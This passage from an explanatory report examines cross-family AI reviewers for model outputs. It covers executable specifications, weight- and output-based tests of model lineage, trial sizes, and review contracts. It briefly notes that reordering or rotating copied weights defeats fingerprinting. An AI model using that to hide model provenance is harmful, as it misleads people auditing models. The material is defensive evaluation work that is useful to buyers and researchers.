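In the pilot by Xu and Chen, reviewers could comment on answers but not change them, and the asymmetry was reversed. Codex made an important point about six of Claude's ten answers, and Claude did so for two of Codex's ten. The two directions used different tasks, and a single Claude model decided which points were important, so these counts don't establish which model is the better reviewer. Still, a model that makes code worse when it rewrites it might be useful as a critic whose comments the author can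 reject.

### Reviewing without a specification

Zietsman argues that changing the reviewer's family leaves a more basic problem unsolved. A reviewer that sees only the code can check whether it is consistent and plausible, but not whether it does what the user wanted. Where the code doesn't make the intention clear, the reviewer relies on assumptions from its training, and a reviewer from another family only brings different assumptions. Zietsman concludes that diversity reduces correlation, while a specification eliminates the circularity of judging code without a separate statement of what it should do.

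The proposed remedy is an executable specification, a set of scenarios that describe what the program must do in particular situations and can be run as tests. AI reviewers would then handle only what the tests can't cover, such as the code's structure.

Zietsman's experiments support a narrower version of this argument. In the first, Claude reviewed code containing five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year. Another Claude model, or possibly the same one, had written the code. Without a specification, the reviewer caught every bug in all five runs. The second experiment used rules from particular professions. At first, comments in the code stated these rules, in effect giving Claude a specification. After Zietsman removed the comments, Claude missed a bond-market rule for estimating interest rates in every run. Each time, it warned about the order of the data and declared the code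 correct.

In the third experiment, which used aviation and medical rules, results did not follow lineage. Claude and Codex caught the same three of the five bugs every time and missed the other two every time. Amazon Q, which runs on a slightly older Claude model, missed a faulty check on ship identification numbers in all five runs, although Claude caught it in all five. The executable scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but their author knew where the bugs were.

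The other studies also limit the argument. Song's reviewers found up to 40% of the planted errors on average without seeing the request, so many faults are visible in the work itself. Showing them the request did not clearly help, and the two Gemini models scored slightly lower with it. That isn't strong evidence against specifications, because the errors were added after Claude had answered the request, and the request may not cover them.

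Xiang and colleagues provided problem statements that were much closer to real specifications. With them, Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so self-review was clearly not circular in that setting. But even with the statements, Codex still broke 13 of Claude's working programs. Zietsman cites research by Jin and Chen which found that models often wrongly judge that correct code violates written requirements.

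Models also make mistakes when they turn a written specification into tests. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone. The developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56% of these suites. Wrong code failed 13 to 84% of them, depending on the model, though few projects had wrong code to test. If the model that wrote the program, or a related one, also writes the tests, both can contain the same misreading. An executable specification removes that risk only if its scenarios come from someone who knows what the program should do.

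The argument is strongest for requirements that exist only outside the code. If aviation rules appear in one developer's training data but not in another's, changing families may help, as Gemini's success with the fuel reserves suggests. But a company's unpublished pricing rule won't be in the training data for either Claude or GPT, so a reviewer from either family is likely to approve code that breaks the rule unless someone states it.

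## How to tell whether two models are related

A buyer who wants a reviewer from another family has to decide what counts as another family, then check whether the model on offer qualifies. There are at least seven ways to define a family.

| Boundary | What it captures | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Who sells the model | Yes, but not always what runs underneath |
| Developer | Private data and tuning methods | Usually, if the developer is honest |
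| Release generation | The data and methods of one period | The version number, but often not the shared training |
| Base weights | Inherited skills and mistakes | Yes, if both models are open |
| Architecture | The design of the network | Yes, for open models |
| Training data | Shared facts and misconceptions | Only if the developer publishes the data |
| Teacher model | Habits learned from another model's output | Rarely, unless the developer discloses it |

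Each boundary misclassifies some real models. Amazon Q carries Amazon's brand but runs on a Claude model, so a customer who escalates from Claude to Amazon Q changes brands but stays in the same model family. Two models can also share a brand without sharing weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) counts two models as related only if a chain of derivation links them, so it treats Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated.

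The developer's name is a better guide, but it fails for Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) confirmed that its weights descend from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They also found that version numbers can mislead in both directions. Llama 3.1 70B shows no sign of descent from Llama 2 70B, although Meta made both. Llama 3.2 3B does share weights with Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta started the smaller model from a cut-down version of the larger one.

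Shared base weights are the most precise way to define a model family, but further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Bradley suggests that Llama 3 70B Instruct is perhaps the most independent second opinion for any other model, which would include the base model it was trained from.

Architecture is weak evidence of descent. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested include six that share the Llama architecture but were trained separately from scratch. Shared training data is also a poor guide, because it links too many models. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) built family trees from models' outputs, and the trees mixed together OPT, Pythia and Falcon models, which come from three different developers. Yax and colleagues point out that all three developers used versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

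Grouping models by teacher can hide where their weights came from. Lu and colleagues, for example, counted DeepSeek's Qwen-based student models as a separate family from Qwen. Perplexity's Decider is even harder to classify because it uses Qwen weights, but some of its training labels came from an OpenAI model.

### Comparing weights

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, and the site doesn't verify the parents that other models list. Their tool looks for evidence of parentage in the weights:

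1. It reads a sample of each model's weights from matching positions. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.
2. It compares the samples in four ways: how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, whether small vectors that scale each layer's signals match, whether the large weight matrices point in the same direction, and whether those matrices have similar singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input.
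3. A logistic regression combines the four results into a probability of descent.
4. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive.

This works because fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little from where they started, while unrelated weights have almost nothing in common. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.)

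In a test on real models, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.4%. One unrelated pair scored 0.66, in the suggestive range.

A similarity score needs a baseline from unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

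Some models have several parents, because developers can merge models by averaging their weights. If *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the matching samples from possible parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

where the shares *α* add up to 1. Bin Adil and Aamir find the shares that fit best. For Monarch-7B, they estimated 37%, 35% and 29%, close to the 36%, 34% and 30% in the published recipe. The method needs a list of candidate parents, and gives misleading shares if the real ones are missing.

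Weight comparison can't detect distillation, because a student model that learns only from a teacher's output doesn't receive any of the teacher's weights. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Anyone who wants to hide a copy can reorder or rotate its weights, which defeats three of the four comparisons.

Further training can make other fingerprints fail. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) continued training a model on computer code, and every earlier method it tested mistook the descendants for models with a different base. The paper concludes that those methods largely detect similar subject matter. A new method based on traces of the random starting weights identified the descendants correctly.

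*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request to identify a model's family. The method assigned all 76 derived models to the correct one of six base families. It always picked the closest of the six, so this doesn't show how it would handle a model from a seventh. In a separate check, however, eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01.

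### Testing for separate starting weights

Zhu and colleagues avoid the need for a baseline by using the order of the hidden units in a layer, which has no effect on the model's output. The order is arbitrary when training begins, and ordinary training does not rearrange it. The seventh unit in one model should therefore still correspond to the seventh unit in a model descended from it, but there is no special reason for it to resemble the seventh unit in a model that started from separate random weights.

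The test pairs the units of the two models so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then checks whether paired units occupy the same positions. For a layer of *h* units, let *dᵢ* be the difference between the position of unit *i* and the position of its partner. The rank correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Suppose a layer has four units. If each one pairs with the unit in its own position, *r* is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and *r* is 0.

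The test converts *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models had separate starting weights. It then combines the p-values from all layers. The tester sets the false-alarm rate in advance by choosing a threshold, and a threshold of 1% flags 1% of unrelated pairs on average.

The 21 models with the same architecture form 210 pairs, and the test found all 69 that were related. The p-values for those 69 were negligible, often too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

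Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for layers in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. A shuffle has to move both sets together, or the output changes. The test matches units between the two models once using each set, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models of different sizes, as it did with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The second test has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values.

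These tests can count two models as independent even if they were trained on the same data. The researchers trained two OLMo models in the same way on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Of the 16 p-values for this pair, one fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce, so the pair counted as independent. A student model also counts as independent of its teacher if it has its own random starting weights. A buyer worried about shared mistakes would still consider both pairs related.

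### Comparing outputs

For closed models, outsiders usually have only the outputs. PhyloLM gives each model 128 unfinished lines of mathematics or code and samples 32 continuations of each. It keeps only the first four characters, so that models which cut text into different tokens remain comparable. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two models' probabilities for a given continuation, their similarity is

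*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

with each sum taken over all prompts and continuations. *S* is 0 if the models never give the same continuation and 1 if their probabilities are identical. An algorithm from genetics then turns the distances, −log *S*, into a tree.

For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the tree built from mathematics prompts matched the known history exactly. With code prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. The method produces a tree rather than a yes-or-no answer for each pair of models, so it has no false-alarm rate. It is less reliable for chat services, which add their own text to each prompt. Yax and colleagues considered only 14 of their 45 closed models free of this problem.

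In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) decide whether one model descends from another. They send random prompts to a model and its suspected parent and count how often the next token is the same. They then repeat the count with control models that are not the parent. They infer descent only if the model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control.

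On two benchmarks with over 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the parents it reported were correct. With more prompts, the test found more true descendants but also made more mistakes, because it began to pick up similarities that did not come from descent. The controls mattered even more, since with only four chosen at random, over 90% of the reported parents on the more varied benchmark were wrong.

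Stemma tests whether one model descends from another by checking whether they share unusual mistakes. Starting from 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it keeps those on which the possible parent clearly prefers the same wrong option, whatever order the options appear in. It then drops questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. The best 40 form the fingerprint, and the suspected descendant's score is the share of its answers to them that repeat the parent's mistakes.

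Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs among 770 pairs of open models, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table gives the AUROC of each method Zhang and colleagues compared, with separate results for base and instruction-tuned models as the possible parent.

| Method | Base model as parent | Instruction-tuned model as parent |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.480 | 0.851 |
| LLMPrint | 0.428 | 0.615 |
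| Nikolić and colleagues | 0.461 | 0.722 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.775 |
| Stemma | 0.964 | 0.970 |

The older methods do no better than chance in the first column largely because the base models received plain text, while many of the suspects received the same text wrapped in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the method of Nikolić and colleagues scored 0.988, compared with 0.965 for Stemma, although Stemma still found more related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

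A test for relatedness can still perform poorly when it compares models' answers to inputs that one model gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven methods on small networks and reports an AUROC of only 0.70 for IPGuard, an older method that uses inputs near a model's decision boundaries. IPGuard sometimes ranked unrelated models above descendants.

Stemma also needs the possible parent's token probabilities to build the fingerprint, so an outsider can't use it on two closed models that both withhold them. Buyers choosing between commercial models are often in this position.

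### Descent does not measure shared errors

Two models with a common ancestor are more likely to share errors, but their common descent is not enough to determine how many. A p-value near zero is strong evidence that two models are related, but it does not measure how similar they still are. Zhu and colleagues got equally tiny p-values for Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and for Llemma, a mathematics model trained from Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens.

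Related models can behave less alike than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the next token and found that Code Llama, which Meta trained from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the original Llama differed from Amber, a model trained separately from it.

Models with no known link can also fail together. Kim and colleagues found this with Google and Writer models. In Bradley's data, all 37 models answered the same 160 questions incorrectly, though a few of those questions had faulty answer keys.

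Even Stemma, which tests descent by comparing mistakes, does not estimate how many mistakes two models share in normal use. Its fingerprint uses questions chosen to separate relatives from other models, so the difference looks much larger than a user would see. On 40 of these questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its base model 39 times, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched that base model only 10 times. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

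### Degrees of relatedness

A yes-or-no label omits most of these differences, but some fingerprints already show degrees of relatedness. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions. The magnitudes help distinguish broad families and model sizes, while the directions help distinguish close relatives.

For a buyer, a simple scale could record the closest documented link between two models:

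- **Same weights:** one model under two names, or a compressed copy.
- **Shared ancestry in weights:** one model descends from the other, or both descend from a third. The amount of later training belongs in the description.
- **Teacher link:** one model learned from the output of the other or of its close relative.
- **Same developer:** the developer is the same, but no link through weights or a teacher is documented.
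- **No documented link.**

Two models can be linked in several ways. A description of the pair should include the evidence for each link, whether a developer's statement, a weight test or an inference from outputs. The order of the links reflects a judgement about how directly they connect the models, not a measured ranking of error overlap.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Perplexity Decider and GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
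|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic for both | Perplexity and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Documented link through weights | None | None; the Decider started from Qwen | None |
| Documented teacher link | None | Some of the Decider's labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, in Luna's family | None |
| Closest documented link | Same developer | Teacher link | No documented link |

Opus and Sonnet may well be more closely related than their grade suggests. The Decider and Luna have a documented connection through Sol, although they look unrelated by brand, developer and known base weights. Fable and Astra have the lowest grade, but most of their errors in *FinGREAT* were on the same passages.

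## Testing a reviewer before relying on it

Lineage poorly predicts how many mistakes two particular models share, so a buyer has to count the shared mistakes on the work the system will do. The simplest test is to give a same-family and a cross-family candidate reviewer the same graded answers from the first model.

### A side-by-side trial

1. Take a random sample of real queries, run the first model on them and grade its answers. Grade with tests, records or people, not with a model from either candidate's family. Read through the errors, because a faulty answer key looks like a shared mistake.
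2. Keep all the errors and a random sample of the right answers. If the system escalates selectively, keep only the queries it would escalate.
3. Run both candidates on every item in fresh sessions, with the same instructions, tools and reasoning effort. As controls, let the first model try again and let each candidate do the whole task alone.
4. For each candidate, record the recovery rate, the share of right answers it spoils, the false acceptance rate if it gives verdicts, and the cost.

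In the small programming trial by Xiang and colleagues, for example, Codex failed 33 of 116 problems, and either Claude or Codex itself then reviewed all 116 programs.

| | Claude as reviewer | Codex as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 26 of 33 (79%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 of 83 (6%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Net gain | 21 problems | 15 problems |
| Extra cost per problem | $0.25 | $0.12 |
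| Extra cost per net fix | $1.40 | $0.95 |

Claude's six additional net fixes cost about $2.50 each. The trial could not measure a false acceptance rate because the reviewers never gave a verdict. It also shows why the controls matter, since Claude working alone solved more problems than either arrangement and cost less.

A sample that contains extra errors will exaggerate the benefit unless the buyer corrects for it. If the first model gets a share *a* of queries wrong, and the candidate corrects a share *R* of those errors and spoils a share *S* of the right answers, the net gain is

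*aR* − (1 − *a*)*S*

A candidate reviewer that corrects 60% of wrong answers and changes 3% of right answers to wrong ones raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the first model is wrong 20% of the time, but by only 0.15 points when the first model is wrong 5% of the time. If the system escalates selectively, *a* is the first model's error rate among the escalated queries.

### Matching the candidates on accuracy

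A buyer who only wants the better system can choose the candidate with the higher net gain for its price. A buyer who wants to know whether lineage caused the difference needs to compare candidates of similar accuracy, because in the earlier worked example a gap of about two points in accuracy cancelled the unrelated model's entire advantage. Changing a candidate's size or reasoning setting may bring their accuracy close enough.

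Finding no significant difference in accuracy doesn't show that they match, since a small sample can miss a large difference. The buyer needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the difference lies within a chosen margin *m*. If the candidates are in fact equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of queries, the test needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *m*²

queries to succeed 80% of the time. Two candidates that each miss 10% of queries, with an error correlation of 0.5, disagree in this way on 9% of them. Showing that they are within two points of each other takes about 1,900 queries. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives about 1,400. At that size the test would succeed only about 60% of the time, because the estimate has to stay clear of both ends of the margin.

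If no close match is available, the buyer should report the difference in accuracy beside the difference in recovery.

### How many errors a trial needs

Suppose the related candidate corrects 58% of the first model's errors and the unrelated one 62%, as in the earlier example. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that the trial would find a significant difference four times in five if the true rates were these. If each candidate gets its own set of errors, each set needs

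*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

errors, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recovery rates. This comes to about 2,350 per candidate, or 4,700 in total.

Running both candidates on the same errors halves the number to collect. It usually reduces the noise too, because the candidates tend to succeed on the same items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for this design, which subtracts 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) from the expression in square brackets. Here *ρ* is the correlation between the candidates' successes on the first model's errors. The last column of the table assumes that the first model is wrong 20% of the time.

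| Design | Errors to collect | Queries to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | 4,700 | 23,500 |
| Same errors, *ρ* = 0 | 2,350 | 11,750 |
| Same errors, *ρ* = 0.3 | 1,650 | 8,250 |
| Same errors, *ρ* = 0.5 | 1,180 | 5,900 |

With a *ρ* of 0.5, the unrelated candidate alone corrects about 14 of every 100 errors and the related one alone corrects about 10. On the other 76, both succeed or both fail. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that such items don't help show which candidate is better, which is why McNemar's test, the standard test for this design, ignores them. The fewer items the candidates disagree on, the smaller the difference a trial can detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends analysing differences question by question instead of comparing two overall scores.

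On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as the unpaired one. The saving may be smaller here, because a set of only the first model's errors leaves out many of the questions that are easy for every model, which raise the correlation.

Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that multiplies a sample size based on one candidate's variance by 1 − *ρ*. In the last row of the table, the shortcut would give about 590 errors, half the right number. The correct formula assumes that the errors are independent, so the trial needs more of them if many come from the same document or software project.

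#### What a small trial can show

With 100 errors and a *ρ* of 0.5, a trial has 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more. The four-point difference would reach significance about 13% of the time, and when it did, the measured difference would be at least 10 points, more than twice the true one. With 300 errors, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is still about 8 points.

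Xiang and colleagues' sample contained 33 errors. Claude's recovery rate was 15 percentage points higher than Codex's, but even if Claude fixed every program that Codex fixed and five more, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06.

A buyer with a sample of a few hundred errors can therefore detect a large difference between two candidate reviewers, or reject one that is clearly inadequate, but can't determine whether a modest advantage comes from lineage.

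### Setting a minimum for capability

A second model has to be capable enough for its role, whatever its lineage. In a cascade it has to do the task itself, while a verifier only has to check an answer, which can be easier.

*Hard2Verify* offers some support for this. When three leading models graded the steps in their own mathematics solutions, the share they graded correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. But the two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so the result shows only that these models did better than approving everything.

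Checking whether a model can solve a task is still a useful first screen for a reviewer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers. They scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Better solvers were generally better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the best solvers.

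Model size is a less reliable way to choose a reviewer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six models review code changes written by a GPT-5.4 agent. When the reviewers saw an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence, Llama 3.1 8B caught 70% of the defective changes and the much larger Qwen3 235B caught 28%. These figures alone don't show that Llama is the better reviewer, because a model that rejects every change also catches every defect. In a smaller set of 32 changes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective ones but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

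A better minimum starts from what the system needs. For a cascade, the net gain on escalated queries has to be positive and worth its price. For a verifier, suppose the first model is right with probability *p* and the buyer wants at least a share *A* of accepted answers to be right. If the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, it must satisfy

*f* / *t* ≤ *p*(1 − *A*) / ((1 − *p*)*A*)

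With a first model that is right 80% of the time and a target of 95%, the limit is 0.21. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers may then accept at most 19% of wrong ones. To be reasonably sure of this from a sample of 100 wrong answers, the buyer should require the verifier to accept no more than 12. The buyer also needs a lower limit on *t*, since somebody has to deal with the right answers the verifier rejects.

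The lowest ratio among the ten reviewers in BOBA-Bench is 0.84, for Claude Opus 5.5, which is far above the required 0.21. That benchmark may be harder than a buyer's own task, but its results show that a recent flagship model doesn't necessarily meet the requirement.

The trial should test the reviewer on errors made by the first model that the system will use. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 is from the same family as this verifier, which may explain part of the difference, but nearly all the verifiers missed more errors from stronger solvers. A trial that uses planted bugs or an older model's mistakes could therefore make a reviewer look much better than it is.

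### Checking that the review took place

A review can fail without leaving an obvious sign, and a careless trial will then record that the reviewer found no faults. Xu and Chen address this in a paper of October 2026 with what they call a review contract, a set of conditions that a review must meet before it counts:

- The reviewer uses a different subscription allowance from the first model.
- It finishes within a time limit.
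- It cannot change the files under review.
- It receives the complete input.
- It returns a usable verdict, and its process ends without an error.
- The system keeps a record of each attempt.

In their pilot, 8 of 20 reviews made a point that mattered. The other 12 found nothing important but still used part of the second allowance. An AI agent had written the tasks, so the pilot doesn't show how often reviews would help ordinary users.

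Other tests exposed faults in Xu and Chen's own software. An earlier version counted a review as complete when the reviewer returned a clean verdict after receiving only 1% of a 300,000-character input. The software also accepted a well-formed verdict from a reviewer whose process had then ended with an error. They found this second fault after beginning a larger study. Because they hadn't recorded how each process ended, they couldn't tell which of the 25 completed observations it affected, so they set all of them aside and started again.

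Failed reviews can also distort a comparison between candidates. Song found 14 failed calls that an earlier analysis had scored as reviews with no findings, eight of them in a single Gemini 2.5 Flash setup. Hiding the original request from Flash raised its F1 score by 3.0 points when the failures were excluded, but by only 0.9 when they were scored as empty reviews. A buyer should report the failure rate separately, since a reviewer that often fails is a poor choice even if its completed reviews are good.

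A separate allowance keeps the cost of reviews measurable but does not make the models independent. Two accounts can use the same model, and so can two providers. For example, Amazon Q and Anthropic both run Claude. The model that ran may also differ from the one named in the settings. Xu and Chen now record the model that each reviewing tool reports, although the tool for Kimi doesn't identify the version that answered.

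### Tests, tools and people

Running a program or looking up a record can expose a mistake that both models would make. A buyer can test such an outside check in the same trial as the two candidate reviewers and compare errors caught, false alarms and cost.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a reliable outside check can add. In BOBA-Bench, an agent completes a chain of 20 requests if the final code passes every hidden test. Without feedback, the ten models completed 51% of chains on average. When the agent was told each time a request failed verification and given one attempt to repair it, the average rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. A repair attempt without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information rather than the extra attempt.

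The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. They also broke working code, and the share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The messages came from the same hidden tests that graded the work, so they were never wrong by the benchmark's standard. An ordinary check would probably add less. Cuadron and Gupta did not test messages from a model reviewer, but their review experiment is discouraging. The lenient reviewers would seldom send a message when the agent needed one, and the strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. In a test of deliberate false alarms, rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting one in two removed most of the gain.

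Models repair more of their failed requests when given more specific evidence. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending three bare messages that didn't name them. With bare messages alone, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one message and 54 to 59% after eight.

A case from Guo and colleagues shows that running a test can catch an error in code that looks correct to a reader. An agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false in a certain setting. Its change checked whether the value was in the list (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the new code still accepted 1 and failed the official test.

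When reviewers received the official test results, five of the six caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms, and two classified all 122 changes correctly. However, these scores mostly reflect the tests rather than the reviewers' own ability to find defects.

Such tests don't exist for most new requests, so Guo and colleagues also tried model-generated tests. They kept a generated test only if it failed on the original code, because a test that already passes can't be checking for the missing behaviour. With these tests and automatic error checks, the system caught 76% of the defective changes but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false rejections occurred when the checks were inconclusive and the case went to the model reviewer.

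People could settle some of those cases instead. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that anyone who runs the program can report that something is wrong without finding the cause, although they tested only messages from hidden tests. When people can check only a few answers, they should check a random sample that includes some the reviewer accepted, because they can't find false acceptances by checking only rejected answers.
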